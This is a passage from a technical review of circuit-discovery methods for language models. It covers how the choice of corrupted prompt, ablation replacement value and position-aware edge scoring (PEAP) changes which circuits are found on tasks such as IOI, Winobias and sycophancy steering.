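| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Name and position | −2.73 |

(The labels follow the example prompts in the benchmark paper. Its text describes the last of these corruptions as changing only the name, which does not fit the example.)

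Position has more than twice the effect of name identity in these heads. Mueller and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues' original fit gave a similar ratio, with coefficients of 2.31 for position and 0.99 for name identity. A corruption that keeps the position fixed, such as new names in the same pattern, therefore hides the stronger signal.

The choice of corrupted prompt would probably change the ranking of the heads. When Mueller and colleagues assigned each signal to whole heads, the best division placed position in three of the four heads and name identity in the fourth. An experiment that varied only position could miss that fourth head. The division is approximate, however. Even when they trained a method to find directions for each signal within the heads' outputs, the mean squared error was above 2, or an error of about 1.5 logits on a typical prompt.

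The third row of the table also bears on the common rule that a corrupted prompt should change the answer. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, offers three types of corruption that change the answer and two that preserve it, paraphrases and added distractors. It reserves those two for testing whether a finished circuit is robust, on the grounds that pairs with the same answer carry no discriminating signal for attribution patching. This is too strong as a general claim. Exchanging the two names in the opening clause leaves "Mary" as the right answer, yet the four heads' outputs from that prompt are enough to make the model prefer "John".

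A better reason to avoid such pairs is that the full model scores about the same on both prompts, which brings the denominator of the faithfulness formula close to zero. An answer-preserving corruption can still help locate a signal, but it is a poor basis for judging the resulting circuit.

These measurements concern signals in four heads, not whole circuits. For its circuit rankings on IOI, the benchmark uses only the version in which a third name replaces the repeated one, so it does not show how many edges would change under the other seven versions. Méloux and colleagues varied the corruption while extracting circuits from GPT-2 small, but only by adding random noise of different strengths to the token vectors. The circuits changed as the noise grew.

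### The same task name can cover different comparisons

Studies of the IOI circuit use different corrupted prompts. Haklay and colleagues use three unrelated names, and the benchmark changes only the repeated name. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of how consistent and task-specific circuits are, uses the swap that reverses the answer. Two of these studies could find different edges in the same model without either making a mistake. The overlap between their circuits would be weak evidence of how stable the IOI mechanism is unless someone repeated both extractions with the same corrupted prompts.

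One study can also use a broader contrast for one task than for another. For entity binding, in which a model must look up the attribute of an item in a list, Rai and colleagues keep the list and change only the item in the final query to one that is not in the list, so the query has no right answer. Everything the model computes while reading the list is the same on both prompts, so it scores zero. For arithmetic, they use an unrelated expression of the same form and length, so nearly anything that depends on the numbers can get a nonzero score. If an arithmetic circuit has more edges than an entity binding circuit, the reason might be this choice rather than a more complex computation.

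Multiple-choice questions can be corrupted in several natural ways, because the model has to identify the right option and also produce its letter. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reorders the answer choices, which changes the right letter but not the question. The question comes first in the benchmark's format, so any recall at the question's tokens scores zero. Edges that compare the options with the question can still have nonzero scores, because the options have moved. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which studies how models answer such questions, uses two corruptions for this reason, one that swaps the correct option's symbol and one that swaps its content.

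The model also has to be able to handle the corrupted prompt. Mueller and colleagues tested this on simple questions about the colour of an object. Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, answered all of the questions correctly, both in their original form and with the right option moved. When random letters replaced A, B, C and D, its accuracy fell to 52%. On easy science questions, the same change lowered it from 73% to 26%. Google's Gemma-2-2B fell from 100% to 70% on the colour questions, while the larger Llama-3.1 8B stayed close to its original 92%.

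If a researcher used the random letters as a corruption for Qwen, about half of the corrupted runs would contain activations from a failed attempt. The edge scores would then measure the difference between success and failure on some pairs, and between two correct letters on the rest. Identical prompts can therefore produce different comparisons in different models.

### Winobias and the choice of several contrasts

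Winobias is a benchmark for gender bias in coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Haklay and colleagues use sentences in which the professions should not affect the answer, and follow each one with "The pronoun she refers to the" (or "he"). They divide the prompts by pronoun and by whether the right answer fits the stereotype. The last column gives the share of prompts that Meta's Llama-3-8B answered correctly.

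| Type | Sentence | Right answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Female | The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them. | doctor | 34.5% |
| Pro-Male | The doctor offered apples to the nurse because he had too many of them. | doctor | 79.2% |
| Pro-Female | The nurse offered apples to the doctor because she had too many of them. | nurse | 81.6% |
| Anti-Male | The nurse offered apples to the doctor because he had too many of them. | nurse | 51.9% |

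One study looked for the components behind biased answers, using Anti-Female prompts on which the model wrongly chose the stereotypical profession. Any of the other three prompt types could serve as the corrupted prompt. Changing "she" to "he" keeps both professions in place and reveals the components that respond to the pronoun's gender. Swapping the professions keeps the pronoun, so a signal that encodes only "female" scores zero. Changing both keeps the conflict with the stereotype, so a component that registers only this conflict would not show up.

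Haklay and colleagues argue that each choice would isolate only a bias-specific part of the full coreference circuit. They therefore replaced activations with an average over 16 examples covering all four types, both when searching for the circuit and when testing it. The average does not favour one profession or pronoun, so edges carrying either kind of information can differ from it. It still preserves whatever all the examples share, such as the general form of the sentence. The model may also never produce this average on a real prompt, which raises separate problems about ablation.

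The case for averaging follows from the design of the prompts, but comparing the circuits from the three contrasts would strengthen it. If those circuits shared nearly all their edges, any one contrast would have been enough.

### Changing only the contrast text

*CircuitSteer* includes an experiment that varies the contrast directly. Its circuits differ from those discussed so far, because their nodes are features from sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features out of many thousands, which are often easier to interpret than whole heads. An edge joins two features in successive recorded layers when both are active on a prompt and their directions are similar. The method scores the edge by how much more often this happens on the target prompts:

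edge score = share of target prompts with the edge − share of contrast prompts with the edge

This method also hides computation shared by both sets of prompts, even though it involves no ablation. An edge that appears on 90% of toxic prompts and 90% of harmless ones scores zero.

The experiment studied two behaviours in Gemma-2-2B, toxic text and sycophancy. The first four conditions below use the same target prompts and differ only in the contrast. The fifth averages over two new random splits of the data, which also change the target prompts. Overlap is the Jaccard index with the reference circuit. "Effect" is how much the resulting steering vectors lowered the toxicity score or the probability of the sycophantic answer.

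| Contrast prompts | Toxicity: edge overlap | Toxicity: node overlap | Toxicity: effect | Sycophancy: edge overlap | Sycophancy: node overlap | Sycophancy: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set (reference) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.167 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.070 |
| New sample from the same source | 0.818 | 0.798 | 0.191 | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.364 | 0.526 | 0.170 | 0.000 | 0.071 | 0.000 |
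| General web text | 0.071 | 0.167 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| Both sets divided again | 0.429 | 0.462 | 0.175 | 0.224 | 0.273 | 0.073 |

The method keeps the top 30 edges, so the toxicity figures correspond to 27 shared edges for a new sample from the same source, 16 for Wikipedia and 4 for general web text. The difference between 27 and 4 is far too large to come from an ordinary change of sample. The steering vectors were still fairly similar to the reference (cosine similarity of at least 0.60), and all of them reduced toxicity.

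The method failed completely on sycophancy with the two unrelated sources of text. The target prompts are multiple-choice questions in which a user introduces themselves and states an opinion. Wikipedia articles contain neither answer options nor a user to agree with, so edges related to this format appear much more often on the target prompts. These edges can fill the 30 places even if they have nothing to do with sycophancy. The paper gives essentially the same explanation, that the score can't isolate sycophancy when the contrast lacks the multiple-choice format.

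The sycophancy result is harder to interpret than the two zeros suggest, because a new sample from the same source also reduced the edge overlap to 0.200 and the effect to a fifth of its original size. The reference circuit may be unusual. In the paper's separate test of random samples, two sycophancy circuits had an overlap of 0.58. Their average effects are exactly the same as those in the last row of the table, which suggests that they are the same circuits. If so, the circuits from the two new splits overlapped much more with each other than either did with the reference circuit. The zero effect from unrelated text is therefore stronger evidence of a format problem than the low overlap is.

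### Narrow and broad contrasts

The usual advice is to make only small changes when corrupting a prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes the aim as changing the information the model must use while preserving as much of the surface structure as possible. The sycophancy failure supports this advice, since Wikipedia text differs from the target prompts in too many ways at once. But even a small change can alter several quantities inside the model, and an experiment on addition by Mueller and colleagues shows how this can lead to a false discovery.

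One study tested whether Llama-3.1 8B represents the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The test was to copy activations from one sum into another and check whether the answer changed as it would if only the carry had changed. In one set of pairs, the tens digits stayed the same and the carry differed, as in 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82. Copying middle-layer activations at the last token produced the expected answers, so those activations seemed to contain the carry.

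But removing the carry from the first sum changes 92 to 82, and so does copying the finished tens digit, 8, from the second, so these pairs can't distinguish the two explanations. With randomly chosen sums, the explanations can predict different answers. If the clean sum is 17 + 25 = 42 and the other is 30 + 47 = 77, removing the carry should give 32, while copying the tens digit should give 72. With random pairs, the attempt to locate the carry failed completely. Mueller and colleagues concluded that the activations in the first test probably represented the tens digit of the answer.

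A similar experiment to find where Gemma-2-2B represents a city's country used either questions about cities or free-form Wikipedia sentences that mention a city. Accuracy was again generally lower with the broader contrast, the Wikipedia sentences. One advantage of this harder test is that the two prompts in a pair are less likely to lead to the same answer by coincidence. A shared answer can make a method look successful when it has isolated nothing.

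Broad contrasts are useful here because they break accidental correlations, as long as they keep the format the task needs. The random sums keep it, but the Wikipedia articles in the sycophancy experiment do not, because they are not multiple-choice questions. In circuit discovery, using a random sum as the corrupted prompt would bring in edges for both operands, the carry and the answer, without showing which edges handle which. Pairs that change one digit at a time could then help to separate them. The benchmark already provides such pairs for arithmetic, and IOI versions that separate name from position, so researchers could extract one circuit per corruption from the same clean prompts and compare the edges.

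## Does it matter what replaces an ablated activation?

A value from a corrupted prompt is one of several possible replacements for an ablated activation. The choice of replacement can change which edges a search finds, and also the faithfulness score of a circuit whose edges stay the same. Studies often use the same replacement for both the search and the test, which makes it hard to tell whether a higher score comes from better edges or an easier test.

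### What each value removes

Replacing an activation with zero removes everything the component contributes, including the part that is the same on every prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* calls zero an arbitrary value because nothing in training makes it neutral.

Replacing an activation with its mean over a set of prompts removes what varies between the prompts and keeps what they share. Researchers can average over all token positions together or over each position separately. Averaging over all positions also removes ordinary differences between positions, such as those between the first word and the tenth. Averaging each position separately keeps those differences, as long as each position has the same role in every prompt.

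Replacing an activation with its value from a corrupted prompt, which many papers call resample ablation, removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. Researchers can also create a corrupted run without writing a corrupted prompt, by adding Gaussian noise to the token vectors of a few key words and letting the model compute the rest. Optimal ablation, which is less common, replaces the activation with a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss.

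Suppose edge A carries 12 when the second name in an IOI prompt repeats and 8 when the first name does, equally often. Edge B carries 10 on every prompt. If the metric rises by 0.5 per unit for both, the scores on a prompt where A carries 12 are:

| Replacement | Value given to A | Score of A | Value given to B | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Mean | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
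| Corrupted prompt with the other name repeated | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

With zero ablation, B scores almost as high as A even though it contains no information about the names. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the choice of ablation depends on what the circuit should explain. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if that mechanism can be taken for granted.

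The example also shows how ablation can put a model in an unusual state, since edge A never carries either 0 or its mean of 10. Conmy and colleagues cite this problem as the argument for using activations from another prompt instead. Those activations do occur in real runs, but mixing them with clean ones may still produce a combination that no prompt would. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges the objections to mean ablation but uses it anyway, partly because it gave much more complete circuits than patching did. This is plausible, because patching can leave a lot of shared computation out of a circuit.

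### Corrupting a clean run or restoring a corrupted one

The edge scores described so far come from noising, which inserts corrupted activations into a clean run. Denoising inserts clean activations into a corrupted run and checks whether the right answer returns. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

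The two tests disagree when components depend on or back up one another. Suppose components A and B both feed into C:

| | Corrupt A alone in a clean run | Restore A alone in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B (AND) | C fails, so the test finds A | C still fails, so the test misses A |
| C needs only one of them (OR) | C still works, so the test misses A | C recovers, so the test finds A |

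Denoising also tends to find a cross-section of a circuit rather than all of it. In their invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Corrupting either component breaks the behaviour, but restoring the neuron's output alone repairs it, because that output already contains the result of the earlier steps on the clean input.

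Real models contain OR structures, such as the IOI circuit's backup heads, which make the name movers look less important than they are. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested searches that combine noising and denoising. They ran ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over the edges, on three tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing circuits found by the combined search damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. When they kept only the circuit, the combined and noising-only circuits were about equally faithful, and the denoising-only circuits were less faithful.

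The combined search also made repeated runs more alike. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, two Edge Pruning runs differed on about 90 fewer edges on average, and two EAP runs on about 5 fewer. Some of the disagreement between runs may therefore come from interchangeable edges, since a noising search needs to keep only one of them.

Chen and colleagues label an edge as OR if only denoising finds it, and as AND if only noising does. An edge close to the cut-off could get either label by chance. They checked the labels by removing one or two edges into the same node. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, as expected if the other edge can replace it.

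For finding backup heads, ablating several heads together seems to matter more than the value that replaces them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how well a ranking separates GPT-2 small's IOI backup heads from other heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating heads one at a time scored from 0.60 with zeros to 0.75 with means. The paper's conditional method, which ablates heads together, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 whether it used zeros, means, resampled values or random values with a matching mean and spread.

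### Noise compared with replaced words

The best-known comparison of corruption methods, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), compares adding Gaussian noise to the token vectors, at three times their standard deviation, with swapping in similar words. It tests only restoration, where activations from the clean run are patched into the corrupted run.

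Their first experiment used 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as one about which city the Eiffel Tower is in, paired with one about a temple in Kyoto. They restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time in GPT-2 XL, at the last token of the subject. When they corrupted the prompts with noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as a sign that the model recalls facts there. When they replaced words instead, the peak nearly vanished. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, replacing numbers gave sharper peaks than noise, by up to a factor of four.

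They then searched for important attention heads in GPT-2 small, using 500 IOI prompts and 300 Greater-Than prompts. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Their lists of heads give these overlaps:

| Task | Metric | Heads found with replaced words | Heads found with noise | Shared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Logit difference | 7 | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
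| IOI | Kullback–Leibler divergence | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0.63 |
| IOI | Probability of the right name | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Greater-Than | Logit difference | 5 | 8 | 3 | 0.30 |

The effect of noise depends heavily on the metric and the task. The two methods differ by a single head on IOI with the logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers gave the right name 0.58 of their attention. With noise on the second "John", they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name recovered 1.04 of the logit difference after a word swap but only 0.49 after noise, where 1 is full recovery.

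The two corruptions also remove different information, which confounds this evidence. The swap replaced the second "John" with "Mary", so a name still occurred twice, whereas noise hid the repetition. The one extra head found with noise, using the logit difference, detects repeated names, as one would expect if the swap leaves its signal mostly intact. Divided attention is also a reasonable response to a sentence in which neither name repeats. Comparing noise with replacing the second "John" with an unrelated third name would better isolate the effect of unusual activations.

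### The same circuit under different tests

Miller and colleagues tested the same set of edges in different ways. They describe an ablation by six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes or edges, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of these choices.

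The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the hand-built IOI circuit came from a test that ablated nodes, used means and followed the circuit's token positions. Miller and colleagues found that other tests changed the result considerably:

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use corrupted values instead of means | Lower (statistically significant for nodes but not for edges) |
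| Ablate at all token positions instead of following the circuit's positions | Consistently lower |
| Average over more prompts when computing the mean | Higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges at particular positions. In the tests closest to that description, the circuit's median score was well above 100%, meaning that it outperformed the full model. If they had started with one of the other tests, they might have trusted their circuit less or included different edges.

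Token positions had the opposite effect on a circuit for completing Python documentation in a four-layer model, where using the published positions produced low scores. Miller and colleagues infer that the circuit's components contribute significantly at positions its definition leaves out.

A third circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing all the model's activations with means gave an accuracy of about a third, the same as guessing. Replacing them with activations from a corrupted prompt gave 0%, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% when tested with corrupted-prompt activations. This doesn't refute the original study, which sought to locate where recall happens rather than find a complete circuit.

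*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found even larger differences. Keeping only the circuit preserved 33% of predictions when the study replaced everything else with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with values from a different input. When the study replaced the circuit's components instead, the three results were within seven percentage points of each other. One likely reason is that the circuit is small, so the first test replaces nearly all of the model and the second replaces very little.

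*Circuit Condensation* reports a similar pattern. It found its circuits by replacing ablated activations with values from corrupted inputs, then tested some of them with mean activations instead. In the tests with means on the Python documentation task, one circuit for Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92, while circuits for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00. Circuits that still scored well with other replacement values generally kept most of the model's edges.

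"Resample ablation" can mean different tests, because the replacement activations can come from a closely matched corrupted prompt, which keeps most of the task's context, or from an unrelated input, which doesn't. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes resample ablation as giving an upper bound on how well a circuit performs alone, but it gave the lowest score in *Through the Looking Glass*.

### Searching with one value and testing with another

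Researchers can see how the replacement value changes the correct set of edges in small transformers that are compiled from a known program instead of trained. Miller and colleagues studied one that outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same in clean and corrupted prompts. Replacing that edge's activation with its activation from a corrupted prompt therefore changes nothing, and the circuit can omit the edge. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the circuit then needs the edge.

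Conmy and colleagues' three search algorithms appeared to make errors when judged against the zero-ablation circuit, but the algorithms used or approximated corrupted values. When Miller and colleagues compared edge-based versions of the algorithms with the circuit for corrupted values, all three recovered it perfectly.

In trained models, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues comes closest to isolating how the replacement value affects the search for a circuit. They ran EAP with different replacement values but always tested the circuits with corrupted values. They measured the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so 0 is best. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits found with corrupted values scored 0.03, compared with 0.29 for means, 0.30 for optimal ablation and 0.75 for random circuits. Corrupted values beat means in all eleven combinations of model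 and task, though the scores were close on IOI in Qwen-2.5, at 0.15 and 0.18.

Since the test was the same for every circuit, the replacement value must have changed the ranking of the edges. It is less clear whether it improved the ranking, because circuits found with corrupted values have the advantage of being tested with corrupted values too, as Mueller and colleagues point out. They also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit, so they could check the edges directly. In that model, EAP did slightly better with means (0.78, where 1 is perfect) than with corrupted values (0.73). This is only one model, but it suggests that the large advantage of corrupted values in GPT-2 small comes at least partly from the matching test.

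### Noise strength and means in recent experiments

Méloux and colleagues extracted circuits from GPT-2 small using nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of about 0.2. They conclude that a circuit depends on the strength of the corruption. This may be because weak noise leaves the answer intact and strong noise always destroys it, while the effect of intermediate noise depends on the random draw. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a similar threshold in factual recall, where slightly less noise than usual let the model recover the right answer.

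Méloux and colleagues also compared seven configurations of the EAP family on the same data. Only three of them differ solely in the replacement value, and all three use EAP-IG and sum the scores. The results below are for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with the median circuit of all seven configurations as the reference and circuit error defined as in their resampling tests.

| Task | Replacement value | Edges | Error | Jaccard index with the reference |
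|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.20 | 0.571 |
| Greater-Than | Mean | 28 | 0.19 | 1.000 |
| Greater-Than | Position-wise mean | 33 | 0.41 | 0.298 |
| IOI | Corrupted prompt | 7 | 0.69 | 0.182 |
| IOI | Mean | 7 | 0.72 | 0.182 |
| IOI | Position-wise mean | 6 | 0.82 | 1.000 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Corrupted prompt | 25 | 0.75 | 1.000 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Mean | 24 | 0.73 | 0.960 |
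| Subject-verb agreement | Position-wise mean | 22 | 0.73 | 0.808 |

The paper highlights an overlap of only 0.086 on Greater-Than, and describes the circuit as almost disjoint. That comparison changes two settings at once, replacing activations with corrupted values instead of means and taking the median of the scores instead of their sum. Changing only the replacement value gives an overlap of 0.571. The two circuits then have 16 and 28 edges, so the larger one must contain all 16 edges of the smaller one (16/28 = 0.571) plus 12 more.

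The low overlap on IOI is weak evidence that the replacement matters. An index of 0.182 means two shared edges out of eleven, and all three circuits' predictions differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. The circuits had between 3 and 33 edges across the seven configurations and three tasks. In this model, resampling the prompts alone had already lowered the index to about a third on both Greater-Than and IOI.

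GPT-2 small gives a better test on IOI, because its circuits had errors of only 0.11 to 0.14. Replacing ablated activations with corrupted values or with means produced the same 20 edges. Using the position-wise mean produced 21 edges, 18 of which were among those 20, for a Jaccard index of 0.783. The position-wise mean may have blended different kinds of words, which Wang and colleagues avoided by averaging within each template.

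The position-wise mean also doubled the error on Greater-Than in the Llama model, from about 0.20 to 0.41. It may have led the search to choose worse edges, or it may have made the test harder if Méloux and colleagues also used it when testing the circuit. Testing all three circuits with each of the three replacement values would distinguish between these explanations.

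## What changes when each token position is scored separately?

Position-wise means give each token position its own replacement value. Researchers can also score edges separately at each position, so that a circuit includes an edge at one token and omits it at another. Early hand-built circuits had this level of detail. The IOI and Greater-Than studies linked heads at different positions by checking where each head attended, which is slow and gives only suggestive evidence of a causal link. Automatic methods usually sum each edge's scores over positions.

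A few gradient methods scored token positions separately before 2025. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) developed a fast estimate of activation patching for large models and scored individual components at each token. According to Haklay and colleagues, researchers had tried the method only on prompts whose positions lined up, and nobody had used it to find circuits. Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores edges at each position and can combine prompts of different lengths.

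### Cancellation and overestimation

Adding scores over positions can go wrong in two ways. Haklay and colleagues illustrate them with edges that have scores at two tokens:

| Error | Edge | Score at token 1 | Score at token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Cancellation | B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cancellation | C | −10 | 12 | 2 |
| Overestimation | D | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Overestimation | E | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
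| Overestimation | F | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Edge A has by far the largest effect at either token, but its two scores cancel, so it ranks below B and C and the search misses an important edge. Edge D has the largest single score among D, E and F, but it ranks last because E and F have moderate effects at both tokens. The search then fills the circuit with less important edges.

Whether these are errors depends on what the circuit is for. The sum is EAP's estimate of the effect of ablating an edge at both tokens together. Ablating A everywhere should barely change the metric, and ablating E everywhere should do more damage than ablating D. A position-aggregated circuit has to keep or drop the whole edge, so the sums are the right numbers for it. They are misleading when the circuit should explain what happens at each token, because A's two opposing effects are then part of the mechanism. They are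 also misleading if the size of a circuit counts every token at which an edge is present, because D then contributes 2 for one place in the circuit, while E contributes 1.5 for each of two places.

To measure how often this matters, Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's edges on IOI in several ways. For cancellation, they compared a ranking that summed absolute scores over all positions and prompts with one that first summed the signed scores over the positions of each prompt, which lets positive and negative scores cancel. For overestimation, they compared the ranking by summed absolute scores with a ranking by each edge's largest absolute score at any position. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to three subsets of the data. The table gives the share of top edges that differ between the two rankings in each comparison.

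| Edges kept | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

In the cancellation test, about 56 of the roughly 325 edges in one ranking's top 1% are missing from the other's. In the control, which compares rankings from different subsets of the data, 13 are missing. The Jaccard index is 0.71 for the cancellation test and 0.92 for the control. The order of the top edges also changes more in the cancellation test, with a rank correlation of 0.76 against 0.985 for the control.

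So how the scores are added matters more here than the sample, although about five in six of the top edges stay the same. The percentages measure disagreement between rankings, not error rates. The sum of absolute scores serves as the better ranking in the first test and the worse one in the second. All these rankings give each edge one score for the whole prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how well a position-aware circuit would do.

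### Edges between tokens

In a graph with one node per head, attention happens inside the node. For example, an edge into the head's key input covers the keys of all tokens together. If the head instead has a separate node at every token, the graph needs attention edges to carry information between tokens.

A head at token t produces the output

zₜ = W · Σⱼ aₜⱼ vⱼ, with aₜⱼ = softmax over j of (qₜ · kⱼ / √d)

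Here vⱼ is the value vector at token j, kⱼ is the key vector there, qₜ is the query vector at token t, d is their dimension, and W is the matrix that maps the result to the vector added to the residual stream. The softmax turns the match scores qₜ · kⱼ into attention weights that add up to 1. The sum runs over token t and all tokens before it.

In PEAP, three edges connect the head at an earlier token s with the same head at token t, one each for the value, key and query. To score them, Haklay and colleagues compute the output z* that the head would have after one of these changes (an asterisk marks a value from the corrupted prompt):

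- **Value:** replace vₛ with vₛ*, and leave the attention weights alone.
- **Key:** replace qₜ · kₛ with qₜ · kₛ*, and recompute the weights.
- **Query:** replace qₜ · kₛ with qₜ* · kₛ, and recompute the weights. The matches with all other tokens keep the clean query.

The score is then

edge score ≈ (zₜ* − zₜ) · gₜ

where gₜ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the head's output at token t. PEAP therefore calculates the change in attention exactly and uses the slope only for everything that happens after the head.

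Suppose a head at the second token of a text can attend to the first and second tokens. The scaled match scores are 1.1 and 0, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are the single numbers 4 and 0, the head's output is 3. Suppose also that the metric rises by 0.5 per unit of output.

| Change at the first token | Scaled match score | Attention weight | Value | Output | Edge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
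| None | 1.1 | 0.75 | 4 | 3 | |
| Corrupted value | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Corrupted key | 0 | 0.50 | 4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Corrupted query | −1.1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | −1.0 |

Scoring each position separately shows whether corruption changes what a head copies or where it attends. In IOI, a name mover's value edge from "Mary" to the last token carries the name, and its query edge carries the signal that directs the head's attention.

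Edges within a token keep the ordinary EAP score. The circuit then grows backwards from the logits at the last token by the greedy method of Hanna and colleagues, except that each new edge may come from an earlier layer at the same token or from the same head at an earlier token. On IOI, a path could run from the logits to a name mover at the last token, across a value edge to "Mary", and down to the token vector at that position.

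### How much larger the graph becomes

Every token needs its own copy of the within-token edges, and the number of edges between tokens grows with the square of the prompt's length. For GPT-2 small, with 32,491 edges per token and three attention edges per head for each pair of tokens, a prompt of n tokens gives

number of edges ≈ 32,491 × n + 3 × 144 × n(n + 1) / 2

A Greater-Than prompt has 12 tokens, so its graph has about 389,892 + 33,696 = 423,588 edges. The published table misprints this entry as "423,59.0", which looks like a similar number with a digit missing. By the same method, Llama-3-8B has about 1.59 million edges when positions are not counted separately. The remaining figures that do count positions separately are averages from Haklay and colleagues.

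| Model and task | Edges without positions | Edges with positions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 32,491 | about 424,000 | 13 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 32,491 | 593,474 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B, IOI | about 1.59 million | 25.7 million | 16 |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias | about 1.59 million | 33.8 million | 21 |

Exact patching takes one run per edge, or nearly 600,000 runs for each pair of IOI prompts, so a gradient estimate is almost unavoidable.

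A larger graph can also have more scores that are nearly tied at the cut-off. Each position-specific score comes from one part of the prompt, so only averaging over prompts reduces its noise. Position-aware circuits could well vary more from sample to sample than aggregated ones, even if they describe the computation better.

### Matching tokens across prompts

Unlike the Greater-Than prompts, the prompts in most datasets differ in length and don't line up token by token. The tenth token of one may correspond to the twelfth of another, so researchers can't simply average the scores at each position.

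Haklay and colleagues address this with a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the whole prompt. A span can contain several tokens, so "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be the subject. Their hand-written schema for IOI has nine spans, applied here to two sentences of different length:

| Span | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | When | While |
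| IO | Mary | Crystal |
| and | and | and |
| S1 | John | Jason |
| S1+1 | went | were |
| action1 | to the store, | commuting to the hospital, |
| S2 | John | Jason |
| action2 | gave a drink | gave a kiss |
| to | to | to |

The first sentence has 14 tokens and the second has 15, counting the comma as a token. Both now fit a graph with nine positions, one for each span. An edge e in this smaller graph, from component u in span A to component v in span B, stands for a set of edges in the real graph of each prompt x:

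fₓ(e) = all edges uᵢ → vⱼ with token i in span A and token j in span B

Its score is the sum of the scores in that set, averaged over the N prompts:

span score(e) = (1/N) Σₓ Σ gₓ(e′), where the inner sum covers every edge e′ in fₓ(e)

A head's value edge from "action1" to the final "to" stands for four token-level edges in the first sentence and five in the second. If the four score 0.3, 0, 0.5 and −0.2, they sum to 0.6. If the five score 0.1, 0.2, −0.1, 0.6 and 0, they sum to 0.8. The span score is the average of the two sums, 0.7. An edge from "action1" to "action2" would stand for 12 token-level edges in the first sentence and 15 in the second.

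After choosing the circuit on the small graph, the researchers map it back to token-level edges. For each edge between two spans in the circuit, they keep every corresponding token-level edge during the faithfulness test, and they ablate the rest.

Both of the original errors can still occur within a span. In the example, the −0.2 cancels part of the other scores, and many small effects can add up in a long span. Short spans reduce the problem but are harder to match across prompts with different wording. Spans can range from a single token to the whole prompt, and when one span covers the whole prompt, positions play almost no role.

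### Having a language model write the schema

Writing a schema by hand requires understanding the task and how the model processes it. Haklay and colleagues therefore had another language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write and apply the schemas. They gave Claude three groups of five prompts, and it proposed a schema for each group, then merged the three. If the merged schema could not be validly applied to at least 80% of the sample prompts, the process started again. An application was valid if the spans came in the right order and every token belonged to exactly one span. Once a schema passed, Claude used it to divide each prompt in the dataset into spans separately.

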